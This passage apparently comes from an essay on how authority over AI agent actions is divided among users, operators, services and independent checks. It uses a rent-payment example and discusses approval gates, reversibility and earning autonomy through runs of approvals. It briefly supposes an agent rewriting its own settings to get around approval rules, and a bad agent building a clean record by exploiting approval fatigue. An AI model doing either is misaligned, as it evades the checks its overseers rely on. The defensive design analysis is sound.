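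A service owner with the final decision can also choose whether to allow agents at all. *Delegation Rights* (2026) frames the dispute as whether a person may have a machine do what she is allowed to do by hand. A service has reasons to restrict automation, such as preventing abuse, but a complete ban also blocks useful work. The bank should be able to refuse a suspicious payment, but that doesn't settle whether it should refuse every payment an agent prepares.

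An independent institution suits cases where permission depends on a fact it knows better than the user or the operator does, and its signed statement remains useful even if the operator is compromised. But such statements take time to collect and don't show what the user wanted. Salfeld-Nebgen also lets each organisation decide which actions are risky enough to need them, so whoever decides can exempt an action from the check.

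### Splitting the decision

A split can combine these strengths. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) argues for separating who proposes, who decides and who executes, so that one component's error can't become an action by itself. It also proposes sending irreversible actions to a person. This is a design argument rather than a test result, but it fits the rent example, where the dangerous routes gave one party several powers.

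*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a more specific split among three authorities. One checks whether the agent's delegated permissions cover the action, another applies the user's own rules, and the third uses the service's description of what the action will change and whether anyone can reverse it. In the rent example, the assistant's token might cover payments, the tenant's rules might allow only saved payees, and the bank might classify the transfer as irreversible. Software then combines the three judgements cautiously.

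The software that combines the judgements needs the same analysis as any other gate. If the operator can replace it or alter all three inputs, the operator can still authorize the action alone. In the rent example, the tenant could approve each new payee and set spending limits, the operator's gate could enforce them, and the bank could verify her approval directly. A compromised operator could still block her rent, but couldn't fake her approval of a new payee.

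Splitting authority among several parties reduces availability. If a payment needs four parties and each is available 99% of the time, all four are available about 96% of the time, assuming their outages are independent. That is a good reason to let any one of them stop a payment immediately, and to split authority this fully only for actions where a delay does less harm than a mistake.

Surapani and colleagues suggest matching the arrangement to the risk. The agent could carry out low-risk reads with a narrowly scoped token, the service would check medium-risk operations, and a person would approve payments, deletions, external messages and changes to permissions.

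### When the model can act alone

For some actions, asking first takes longer than fixing mistakes. Suppose the assistant files 1,000 emails a year. At ten seconds each, the tenant would spend nearly three hours approving them. If the assistant misfiles 2% and each mistake takes a minute to correct, fixing them takes 20 minutes. The harness can let the model choose the folders, provided a fixed rule prevents the model from deleting or sending anything.

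Such a rule still comes from outside the model. It makes the agent's own domain sufficient for a limited class of actions, and somebody has accepted that risk in advance. Wu and colleagues don't consider it inherently wrong for one domain to be sufficient, and the arrangement seems reasonable for filing email.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists five properties that should determine how far to automate an action: the harm if it is wrong, whether someone can undo it, how quickly the decision is needed, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker can influence it. Reversibility matters most because it limits the harm an error can do. When there is too little time for a competent person to review each action, the choice is between letting the system act without that approval and not automating the action. A temporary freeze on a tenant's outgoing payments is a good candidate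 for automation because she can lift it later, although a hostile email might trigger the freeze and make her rent late.

Small changes can have large effects if they alter what the agent may do next. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform where, under the standard approval policy, agents must ask before submitting a computing job but can edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking. Writing anywhere else in the user's home folder requires approval, because the agent might change its own settings or a file that runs at login. This rule protects those settings only if the agent can't change them another way, such as through a shell command that runs without approval.

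*Let the Agent Do It? (2026)* similarly distinguishes deleting something a user can easily restore from changing a system irreversibly. The operator should test that recovery works, since a backup the agent can delete doesn't make its actions reversible. The operator should also limit the total number of small actions, because a thousand reversible changes may be impractical to undo.

An agent could earn more freedom through a record of good decisions. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) proposes allowing unsupervised action in one category of work after *N* consecutive human approvals, with any rejection resetting the count to zero. If the agent's proposals are acceptable with probability *p*, the expected number of approvals before it reaches such a run is

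*(1 − pᴺ) / ((1 − p)pᴺ)*

The paper gives 202 approvals for changes to documentation and 965 for changes to a program's business logic. The formula produces 202 from an error rate of 10% and a run of 29 approvals in a row, and 965 from an error rate of 2% and a run of 149. An agent that never made a mistake would need only 29 approvals for documentation or 149 for business logic. The operator chooses the error rate it will tolerate, so a bank can demand more evidence than a small startup.

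This is practical for frequent, low-value work, but not for rent. At one payment a month, even 29 perfect proposals would take more than two years, and 202 approvals would take almost 17. *Let the Agent Do It?* also warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to finish, so a bad agent could build a perfect record if the tenant taps yes every time.
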